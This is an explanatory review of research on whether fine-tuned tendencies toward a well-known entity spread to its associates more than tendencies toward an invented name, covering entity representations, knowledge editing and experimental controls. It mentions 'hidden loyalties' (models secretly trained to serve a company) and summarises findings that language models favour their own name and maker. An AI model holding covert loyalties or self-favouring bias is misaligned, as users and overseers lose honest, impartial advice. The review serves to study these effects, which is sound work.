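# How a language model's prior knowledge about an entity shapes fine-tuned dispositions toward it

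## What does a model know about an entity before fine-tuning?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can make a model politer or better at law, or give it a lasting tendency to favour, distrust or serve a particular person, company or country.

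Fine-tuning can give a model a tendency toward an entity, which is any named thing the model can have knowledge of. Apple and France are known entities because a model learns many facts about them in pretraining. An invented name is one that somebody made up and that the model has learned nothing about. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether a tendency spreads further into matters the training examples didn't cover when it is toward a known entity than when it is toward an invented name. The answer matters for hidden loyalties, among other things, because it would help predict whether a model secretly trained to serve a company will also serve the company's founder.

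### From a name to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, for instance, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one position in the text to another. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds information that pretraining stored in the model's weights, the network's adjustable numbers.

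The early layers combine the tokens of a name into a single unit. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave Llama 2 7B real words and nonsense strings made by shuffling fragments of real words. A simple classifier using only the vector at the last fragment could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy in the middle layers. The model seems to treat names of several tokens, such as "Neil Young", the same way. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in the early layers, the vector at the last token of such a name loses information about the separate tokens, as one would expect if the model were combining them.

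More important here, the model then adds information about the entity to that unit. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They translated the vector at the last token of the name back into words. For Iron Man, the top words included Marvel, Ultron, Tony, Stark and suit. Across many entities, close to half of the top fifty words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. When they translated the average of the name's input token vectors instead, the share was only about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The models' layers must therefore add most of this information, and the team traced it mainly to the early feed-forward blocks. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the answer to the prompt.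 When the team blocked information from passing from the name to the end of the prompt, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

Two details of this process matter for how a trained tendency spreads. First, these models process text from left to right, so they form the vector for "Beats Music" before they reach "is owned by", and they retrieve the associated material whether or not the rest of the sentence needs it. Second, this material includes whatever the model links to the entity, rightly or wrongly. The top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. For an invented name, the early layers have much less to retrieve.

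A model comes to associate these things with a name mainly through repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, and that this holds from early in pretraining. But *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to pretraining text, found some facts that were learned and forgotten in ways that did not match how often they appeared. Some entities are also mentioned far more than others. In the training text of the open model OLMo 2 13B, a few of 215 countries and territories, including the United States and France, account for a large share of the mentions. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), which made these counts, also found that they correlate with land area (r = 0.62), so a model can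 do fairly well at comparing countries' sizes by guessing that the one mentioned more is larger. How often an entity is mentioned can therefore affect what a model assumes about it, apart from any particular fact.

### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining and fine-tuning normally use the same procedure, gradient descent. For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the desired text. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

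$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Under this rule, training on one sentence can also change how the model handles others. The weights used to process "Apple makes excellent phones" are also used for sentences about Samsung, and some of them for sentences about pies. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses how a single update on one example shifts a model's confidence in another. Apart from a normalising term, the shift depends on how similarly the network processes the two examples, and on the gap between the model's prediction for the training example and the target text. Training on an example that the model already predicts well therefore changes its predictions very little, on that example or any other.

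### Measuring familiarity

Comparing known entities with invented names requires a measure of how well a model knows an entity. The most direct measure is a count of the entity's mentions in the pretraining text, but this only works for models whose makers have released that text. Researchers must also decide which names to count, because one entity can have several. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the open model Pythia 12B's accuracy on questions rises with the frequency of the particular spelling and, more strongly, with the frequency of the entity itself.

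A knowledge graph provides an external proxy for how much a model knows about an entity. Wikidata, for example, is a public database that stores entities as nodes and facts as links between them. The number of links an entity has roughly indicates how much people have written about it.

Researchers can also test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact "HighlyKnown" if the model always answered correctly and "Unknown" if it never did, and left out everything in between. This method grades single facts, and a model may know a company's founder but not its headquarters.

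An entity doesn't have to exist to count as known by these measures. Sherlock Holmes is a known entity, because a model is familiar with famous fictional characters in much the same way as with famous people. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly separates such characters from newly constructed entities.

Finally, researchers can look for signs of knowledge in the model's internal activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into a small number of active directions. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one direction that is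 active almost only for known entities, whatever their type, and another that is active almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity direction, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity direction.

These directions also affect how the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity direction in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused nearly all questions, even about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-entity direction made it supply facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The unknown-entity direction works partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, so they retrieve less information from it. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, before any chat training, so fine-tuning had apparently attached a new behaviour, refusal, to a distinction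 that was already in place.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, built on this work with four Polish models of the Bielik family, from 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 well-known entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 fabricated ones, such as "Roman Lewandowicz", whose name resembles that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Every prompt asked for one sentence on who or what the entity was. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the model's internal activity was at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

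This measure separated well-known from fabricated entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at every model size. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen well-known entity ranks above a randomly chosen fabricated one, so 0.5 is chance. The measure separated well-known from obscure real entities equally well, so odd spelling in the fabricated names cannot explain the result. Obscure and fabricated athletes were harder to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82.

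The models recognised the famous athletes far more reliably than they answered questions about them. A strict grader marked the answers fully correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes, in order of model size. A more lenient grader put the figures at 6, 16, 24 and 33. A typical error was to identify the athlete correctly but add a title that he or she never won. The strict figures are somewhat too low, since that grader also failed answers cut short by the length limit, and Brzezinka tested answers for athletes only. Even so, a model can evidently recognise nearly all the names while knowing few reliable facts about them. If a trained tendency spreads through an entity's associates, recognising the entity's name is not enough for it to spread.

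Outside measures of an entity's popularity can be poor proxies for a model's familiarity with it. In a pilot with the Bielik and Gemma-4 models, internal familiarity tracked Wikipedia page views closely (a rank correlation of 0.75), and Wikidata's count of linked Wikimedia pages worked equally well. A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish entities and found weaker correlations, which averaged 0.28 to 0.57 in the two model families adapted to Polish and were at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 distinguished real entities from fabricated ones but little more. An entity that is famous in Poland may be close to an invented name for a model trained mostly on other languages, so familiarity has to be measured on the model itself.

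### Dispositions, and three ways for them to spread

A disposition is a stable tendency to treat an entity in a certain way, such as favouring, distrusting or serving it. It differs from a belief, which here means only a claim that the model repeats and builds on as true. For example, a model can state accurately that a company paid a large fine and still recommend the company's products whenever it can.

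In the Polish experiments, the Bielik models refused only twice in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or non-existent people. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4 12B refused every time for 24 of the 42 fabricated athletes. A signal that an athlete is unfamiliar can be read from both model families, but only Gemma acts on it. Evidence from knowledge editing, the practice of changing single stored facts, therefore needs careful interpretation, because a result about what a model states may not hold for what it does.

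Suppose now that someone fine-tunes a model to praise Apple, using examples that mention only the name "Apple". *Spread* is any resulting change in the model's behaviour toward things that the examples left out. It can take several forms:

- *Propagation* follows logically from the training. The model also praises "the company that makes the iPhone", which is the same company under another description.
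- *Spillover* reaches associated things without any logical reason. The model becomes warmer about Steve Jobs, or cooler about Samsung.
- *Interference* is damage. The model starts to make mistakes about who manufactures which phone, or its answers on unrelated subjects get worse.

A fact has many logical consequences. Praise has few, and so for dispositions most of the interest lies in spillover.

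### The hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis is that a disposition trained toward a known entity spreads through the associations the model already has. When a model is trained on praise for Apple, each occurrence of the name produces a vector that also encodes Jobs, phones and other associations, so the update changes how the model responds to all of them. Other names that share many of these associations should then get part of the change. The same praise for a made-up company, say Brindlock, should spread much less because the model has few associations with the name.

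*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives some evidence that new learning can follow associations a model already has. Mehri and Schütze taught models arbitrary emblems for places in a novel, such as a crab for Paris, without telling them that the emblems were assigned by continent. When a model's existing knowledge had a suitable form, it also gave the crab to Munich. The experiment tested emblems rather than attitudes, and used only places the model already knew.

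One rival view holds that unfamiliar material spreads more than familiar material. The best evidence for it comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when they trained the model on known facts alone, so the new facts caused the drop.

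This is weaker support than it looks, for two reasons. First, the experiment varied whether the *fact* was new, and training on a known fact could hardly have changed the model, because its prediction was already close to the target. Praise for Apple, by contrast, teaches the model something new about a company it already knows. Second, the same team found that a new name does harm only to the extent that it resembles old ones. They taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names spliced from real cities, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. With a million such facts, the spliced names reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the codes reduced it by between 0 and 4. With ten thousand facts, names that mixed city fragments and code fell in between, in order of their resemblance to real cities. So an invented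 name may have neighbours because of its spelling, and "Brindlock" might disturb what the model knows about real companies in a way that a string of random characters would not. But these results concern interference with facts, at a scale of thousands of new names, and it is an open question whether a disposition toward a single new name does anything similar.

The other rival hypothesis is that familiarity changes where a disposition spreads more than how far it spreads. Training a model to praise Apple might also make it warmer toward Jobs and the iPhone, and more hostile toward Samsung. The model has no such associations with Brindlock, so training it to praise Brindlock might instead make it slightly warmer toward companies in general, or toward whatever the user happens to mention. The total change could be about the same for both names. If so, an experimenter who tested only founders,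 products and competitors would find a large difference between them, but broader testing would show a small one.

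## How would one compare a known entity with an invented name fairly?

If an experimenter trains one copy of a model to praise Apple and another to praise the invented name Brindlock, and the Apple copy changes more in its answers about other things, that alone would show little. The training might have worked better for Apple. A fair comparison needs a common measure and several controls. The design below combines controls that researchers have so far used separately, and does not come from any published study. It is the standard for judging the evidence that follows.

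### Measuring spread

Before and after training, the model answers many questions that make it choose between two names. A name's score is the percentage of questions in which the model favours it. Three changes in score matter:

- The *direct effect* (D) is the change toward the trained entity itself, here Apple or Brindlock.
- The *associate effect* (A) is the average change toward its associates, such as Steve Jobs and the iPhone.
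- The *background effect* (B) is the average change toward unrelated things of the same kind, such as the founders and products of companies that have nothing to do with Apple.

Normalised spread is then

$$S = \frac{A - B}{D}$$

Subtracting B removes any general change, for instance if the model has become warmer about everyone. Dividing by D allows for training that worked better on one target than on the other. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative:

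| Target | D | A | B | Normalised spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known entity | 40 | 12 | 2 | (12 − 2) / 40 = 0.25 |
| Invented name | 40 | 4 | 2 | (4 − 2) / 40 = 0.05 |

The known entity's associates gain three times as much as the invented name's associates, but the known entity's normalised spread is five times as large. The ratio is higher for normalised spread because half of the invented name's associates' small gain is background, which normalising removes.

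Rivals need separate treatment because if praise for Apple makes the model warmer about Jobs and cooler about Samsung, the two changes cancel out in a simple average. The ratio can also hide the very wide spread that the second rival hypothesis predicts. If praise for Brindlock raised every company's score by 4 points, its normalised spread would be zero. So an experimenter should report A, B and D alongside the ratio. The experiment would also need many companies of each kind, since an error of only 4 points in A shifts S by 0.1 in this example.

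### Giving an invented name some associates

Brindlock has no associates, so the experimenter cannot measure an associate effect until the model has learned an invented background for it, including a founder, a few products and a rival. The usual way to teach this is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated articles and reports that treat the invented facts as true.

Unfortunately, this also makes the model more likely to describe other invented names as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on documents featuring an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model, PRISM-4. They then measured the probability the model gave to "real" over "fictional" as a description of various names. This rose from 17% to 94% for Nexus Research and PRISM-4, as intended, but also from 6% to 60% for unrelated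 invented names such as Orrenhaus Labs. It stayed at about 91% for real entities.

The background therefore has to be measured on names of the same status. Brindlock's founder and products are inventions too. If the experimenter compared them with real founders and products, a general shift in how the model treats made-up names would look like spread from Brindlock. It is safest to measure both kinds of background in both copies of the model. (These figures concern whether the model treats a name as real. Nobody seems to have checked whether favour shifts in the same way.)

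The gap between real and made-up names also depends on how the belief is measured. When Nutter and colleagues read the same belief from the model's internal activations, the gap again narrowed, mainly because the figure for real names fell from 76% to 60%. The figure for made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%.

To reduce the problem, the experimenter can take the "before" scores after the biography stage and give the Apple copy a similar number of documents about Apple. The experimenter can also put a fixed tag in front of every training document, which lowered the figure for made-up names from 59% to 28% but weakened the trained behaviour by about 13 points. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about many different facts, with each fact stated in a tag before its document. This model still distinguished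 real from invented entities well, unlike models trained on documents about a single fact. However, it was meant to act on a fact only when the tag supplied it, so Brindlock's biography would be in the prompt and not in the weights.

The invented names also need checking. Nutter and colleagues searched the web for each of their invented names and dropped any that the model treated as real before fine-tuning.

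### Other differences between the two names

Before fine-tuning, a model may well have a disposition toward Apple but has none toward an invented name such as Brindlock. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One brand was real and nine were fictional. The models chose the real one in all 670 trials, so training a model to favour that brand could not have raised its selection rate.

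Yet in head-to-head comparisons, a rating advantage of only about 0.075 stars offset this preference, enough for the fictional brand to win half the time. An experimenter could therefore adjust the products' ratings until the untrained model chooses each brand equally often, which leaves room for the score to move in either direction. Training some copies to praise their target and others to criticise it would also help. If the known entity shows more spread in both cases, an initial liking for it is unlikely to be the reason.

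Establishing a model's starting preference requires asking in more than one way. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) lists 26 product categories in which models usually named one brand but picked a different one in a two-turn version of the question. The usual answer was often a market leader such as Google or Walmart, whereas in the two-turn version models chose brands such as DuckDuckGo and Aldi.

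Names also differ in how the tokenizer splits them. "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) studied how the number of tokens in a first name relates to a model's treatment of it. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined nearly half a million first names and found that only 4,052 were single tokens in all twelve tokenizers they tested. They then built 200 pairs of one single-token name and one split name, matched on frequency, length and associated demographic group. The models' internal states still differed between the two kinds of name in tasks such as judging a job applicant's competence. Tokenization may not be the cause, since nobody knows how often each name occurred in the models' pretraining text. A fair comparison would therefore use known companies whose names split into as many tokens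 as the invented ones. The invented names should also look like company names, given what Kaplan and colleagues found about made-up cities with realistic names.

The model may also learn about one target faster. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, it mastered the facts it already knew within one or two passes through the training data and learned the unknown ones later. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on new individuals learned about them slowly and quickly lost knowledge of earlier ones. If both copies train for the same number of steps, the experimenter may therefore be comparing a fully learned disposition with a partly learned one.

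Dividing by D is meant to correct for this, but it assumes that side effects grow in proportion to the direct effect, which they may not. In a test with five false claims, Nutter and colleagues compared an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, with the final model. The model's belief in the claims rose from 84% at the checkpoint to 93% at the end. The gap between real and made-up names fell from 87 points before training to 60 at the checkpoint, then rose to 67 by the end. So the side effect was larger when the direct effect was smaller. It is better to stop training each copy when it reaches the same direct effect, say 40 points, and to report how the scores changed up to that point.

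Scores near 0 or 100% cause a related problem because they have little room to move in one direction. Starting near 50% avoids most of it. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can convert each score *p*, written as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 90% is about the same size as one from 90% to 98.8%. The conversion doesn't work for scores of exactly 0 or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite.

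Finally, training a model on praise for Apple also repeatedly exposes it to the name "Apple". Training another copy on the same number of neutral sentences about the company would show how much of the change comes from this repetition alone.

### Conditions in between

Even with these controls, Apple differs from Brindlock in several ways at once. The model recognises Apple's name and links it to many other things, and the name appeared in a huge number of its training texts. Three intermediate conditions would help to separate the effects of these differences.

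A fair comparison should include an obscure but real entity. It should also include real names that sound invented, so that the experimenter can separate the effect of an odd name from the effect of unfamiliarity. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) does this with questions about countries: Karvistan is invented, Nauru is real but obscure, and Vanuatu is real but sounds made up.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested shopping advice by having four models rank five product pages, changing only the names on one page. That page usually ranked near the middle, so it could move up or down. It ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product names than under invented ones. When the product name was kept the same and invented, the page ranked 0.19 places higher under a less popular real brand than under an invented brand. A more popular brand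 did not do significantly better than the less popular one. For these rankings, whether the brand was real mattered more than how popular it was, although even the less popular brands were ones that models had mentioned unprompted. If spread behaves in the same way, it should jump between invented names and obscure real ones. If it depends on how many associates the model knows, it should keep rising from obscure entities to famous ones.

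Another comparison uses two copies of the model, one taught a biography for the invented name Brindlock and one not. Both are tested on the same founders and products, but only the first learns that these belong to Brindlock. If praise then spreads from the taught Brindlock to its associates as far as it spreads from Apple to its own, having associates is enough to explain the spread. If it spreads much less, the way pretraining stores associations probably matters too.

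The last is a known name with swapped facts. Before any praise, the model learns that Apple has a different founder and different products. If the praise later spreads to the new founder, it follows the recently taught link. If it spreads to Jobs, it follows the old one. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses a simpler swap to separate names from content, replacing real names in a text with fictional ones, and vice versa, while leaving every other word alone. However, swaps can leave clues to the original. When Monaco and colleagues replaced all the names on a page and asked which real brand it belonged to, the models guessed correctly in 38% of cases. The experimenter would therefore have to check how much of the model's earlier knowledge of Apple remains.

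### A precedent: the invented rival

The nearest thing to a fictional control for favouritism is in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), a study of how models rate themselves. The researchers gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to assign each one to one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means the model gave every positive word to its own name and every negative word to its rival's.

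GPT-4o showed no preference (0.51 against Claude) when the researchers used it through OpenAI's API without the usual opening instruction that tells it what it is. It scored 0.91 when told it was ChatGPT. When told it was Claude, it scored 0.004, meaning nearly all the good words went to Claude. Mentioning the name was not enough to cause this, since telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often made it favour the rival more strongly.

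The team then repeated the test with an invented rival, telling the model "You are Kingo, a large language model trained by Ramp AI." GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Kingo was 0.923 when it was told that it was ChatGPT and 0.001 when it was told that it was Kingo. Its preference for OpenAI over Ramp AI likewise fell from 0.996 to 0.000 with the same change of identity. So the self-preference persisted against an invented rival, and it switched to the invented name when the model was told that name was its own.

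These scores allow a rough comparison between real and invented rivals. The table shows how much the score changes, in points out of 100, when the rival's identity is given instead of the true one. The ratio is the company's shift divided by the model name's shift. It is similar to normalised spread, but without the correction for background.

| Model tested | Rival | Shift for model name | Shift for company | Ratio |
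|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94 | 88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91 | 83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | Kingo (invented) | 92 | 100 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 43 | 41 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 78 | 61 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kingo (invented) | 86 | 76 | 0.88 |

The preference carried over to the invented company about as well as to the real ones, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The instruction named the company, so the model did not need to know anything about it. Several scores were also at or near their limits, and because every choice was between two names, warmth toward Ramp AI cannot be told apart from coolness toward OpenAI. Most importantly, Lehr and colleagues set the identity with a prompt and left the model's weights unchanged, so the results cannot show how far the effects of training would spread.

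The tests on chief executives come closer to the question, because the instructions did not mention the executives and the model had to link them to their companies from its own knowledge. The shifts in these tests were smaller. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT rather than the rival model, its preference for OpenAI's Sam Altman was 29 points higher against Google's Sundar Pichai and 14 points higher against Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Gemini's preference for Pichai changed by only about one point, but it was around 95% or more under either identity. These tests had no invented counterpart, because Ramp AI had no chief executive for the models to know.

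## Do edited facts travel further from famous entities than from new ones?

Researchers have made a comparison similar to the one between Apple and Brindlock by editing single facts about famous and obscure entities with the same methods and checking which other answers changed. Other teams taught models about entities that first appeared after pretraining ended. These experiments mostly measure propagation (logical consequences) and interference (damage), and are less informative about spillover.

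### How ROME edits a fact

Editing methods break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as the musician Prince, "sibling" and Tyka Nelson. An edit makes the model give a different object for the same subject and relation. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a well-known 2022 method, treats a feed-forward block as a lookup table. At the last token of the subject's name, a weight matrix $W$ in the block multiplies a key vector $k$, which identifies the subject. The result is a value vector $Wk$, which holds information about the subject.

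ROME first searches for a value $v^*$ that would lead the model to the new object. It then changes the matrix so that the same key returns this new value:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

Here $u$ is the key, adjusted so that the change disturbs the keys of ordinary text as little as possible. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

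The formula also gives the side effects within that block. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts by

$$W'k' - Wk' = \frac{u^\top k'}{u^\top k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

Part of the change meant for Prince therefore also reaches other entities, but only those whose keys overlap with his (as measured by $u$). Questions about Prince's mother or birthplace produce keys much like the one in the edit, so their answers are especially at risk of changing too.

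Three other methods appear in the experiments below. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. MEND trains a second network that turns the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a small, targeted update. In-context editing leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt. (Researchers have also used ROME to delete facts.)

### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test what else changes after an edit. One of their examples gives Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six criteria then apply:

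| Criterion | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince, because being a sibling works both ways |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's new sibling is Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling, because Prince founded that label |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has Carminowe as a sibling |
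| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test for interference, and the other four criteria test for propagation.

Cohen and colleagues define an edit's *severity* as the number of facts it should change. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome. Giving Prince a new sibling changes much less. More facts are usually attached to famous entities, so edits to them tend to be more severe.

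The benchmark has three subsets:

- *Recent* contains 2,000 true facts that had only lately entered Wikidata, so that the models of the time could not know them.
- *Random* contains 1,000 false facts about entities from all levels of popularity, most of them obscure.
- *Popular* contains 1,000 false facts about entities whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

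Subjects in the popular subset average 115 facts in Wikidata and about 7,400 page views a day, compared with 13 facts and 68 daily views in the random subset.

### Fewer logical consequences for famous entities

The experiments used old models, ranging from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits after which the model gave the new object when asked directly, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit.

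If a change spreads further from a known entity, more of its logical consequences should follow. The scores for logical generalisation show the opposite:

| Method and model | Random subset | Popular subset |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| ROME, LLaMA 7B | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| New fact in the prompt, LLaMA 7B | 71.1% | 57.2% |
| New fact in the prompt, GPT-3 | 69.0% | 31.0% |

Cohen and colleagues suggest severity as the reason. But severity alone can't explain a lower percentage, because each consequence counts separately. The many facts around a famous entity would also have to make each consequence harder to change, for instance by continuing to support the old answer.

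The results on interference are mixed. After an edit, GPT-2 more often kept other correct answers to the same question when the entity was popular, such as Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling. But the benchmark has only about one such question for every two edits. It has many more questions on relation specificity, which tests whether the model still answers other questions about the entity correctly. After ROME edits, LLaMA still answered 38.9% of these correctly for random entities but only 20.6% for popular ones. In the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were almost identical (50.7% and 50.8%).

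When an expected consequence of an edit failed to follow, the model had usually still changed its answer. The team sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of method and model. With ROME on LLaMA, the model kept its original answer in only 20.5% of failures. In 45% it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. These two kinds of change made up at least 68% of failures in every combination. An edit can therefore score low on propagation and still change many related answers. The team did not sort the failures by how famous the entity was, so the results don't show whether these changes were more common for famous entities.

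### Is fame the reason?

The popular and random subsets differ in their questions as well as in the fame of their entities. The filter removed a much larger share of questions from the random subset, because the models knew little about obscure entities. For GPT-2, 71% of the questions in the popular subset passed, compared with 33% in the random subset. For LLaMA, the figures were 87% and 49%. The remaining questions about obscure entities are ones a model could answer while barely knowing the entity, and many of them are probably easy to guess.

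*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, raises a similar problem. It tested 100 popular edits on models that fill in masked words and, for comparison, on ordinary models that write from left to right. Depending on the condition, between 18 and 99 of the edits passed the check for whether they had worked. The paper warns against comparing scores from such different sets of edits without accounting for the difference.

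The edits in both subsets were also false. The claim that Bill Gates was married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina contradicts something models have learned well, while a false claim about an obscure person may contradict nothing they have learned. Edits about more famous entities in this benchmark therefore tend to contradict more of what the model has learned, whereas praise for Apple need not contradict any fact about the company.

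Two further comparisons suggest that the gap in logical generalisation doesn't come only from how an edit spreads through the weights. First, there was also a gap when the new fact was only in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. On LLaMA this gap was 14 points, compared with 32 for ROME. Second, GPT-3 scored only 33.3% on the recent subset, close to its 31.0% on the popular one. The recent facts were true and their subjects had about 190 page views a day, so false facts or very famous subjects can't explain the low score. The random subset is the outlier, which may have more to do with its questions than with its entities.

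RippleEdits is fairly good evidence that changing a fact about a famous entity doesn't automatically change everything that depends on that fact, but much weaker evidence that fame reduces propagation. It includes no invented names as subjects, and it doesn't test whether a changed fact about Prince affects answers about other musicians, for example.

### Later work on well-known facts

Later studies have rarely repeated the comparison. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), for instance, still uses RippleEdits but tests only the popular subset.

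*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) is a partial exception. Ma, Ju and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit false facts into Llama 2, and grouped the facts by three measures of popularity: the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject had in Wikidata, and the number of short paths connecting the subject to the object. Success stayed high in all groups when questions used the edited fact's original wording, but it was lower for popular facts when the questions were rephrased. On rephrased questions in the most popular groups, ROME's success rate was about 14, 21 and 9 points below its average on the three measures, and MEMIT's was 11, 13 and 7 points below. Answering a rephrased question requires no inference from the new fact, so edits about famous subjects were already less reliable before any inference was needed.

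Editing a fact seems to leave the old one in the model. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful edits with MEMIT and had GPT-4 chat with the edited model about related subjects. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer and then went back to the original. In 16% it described a real entity as fictional, and one model described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by somebody else. The team did not split these conversations by popularity, but the result fits the idea that a model has a stronger original answer to return to when the entity is famous. In the common benchmarks, the model often has no strong original answer. Before any edit, it assigned the original answer no higher probability than the false one for 16% of the facts in one benchmark and 43% in another.

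This difficulty only partly applies to trained dispositions. Giving Bill Gates a new spouse replaces a stored object, whereas "Apple makes excellent phones" does not replace one in the same way. But if a model already had a strongly negative disposition toward Apple, training it to praise the company might be similarly difficult.

More recent work separates two things that fame tends to combine. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, ran five editing methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. The edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The team then compared edits by properties of the surrounding facts inside the model:

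- *Entanglement* is the degree to which two facts tend to move together when the weights change, as a result of pretraining. With most methods, more entangled facts followed the edit more often, and the link with damage was weaker.
- *Density* describes how closely the facts that should stay the same lie together. Denser regions suffered more damage, with no comparable gain in propagation.

Both properties come from the model itself, and Huang and colleagues did not relate them to fame. They also measured these properties without varying them experimentally, so the patterns are correlations. But famous entities plausibly have more of both. If so, greater prior knowledge of an entity would help some consequences of an edit follow, but would also expose more unrelated facts to damage. The average result for famous entities could then go in either direction, depending on which facts the benchmark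 tested.

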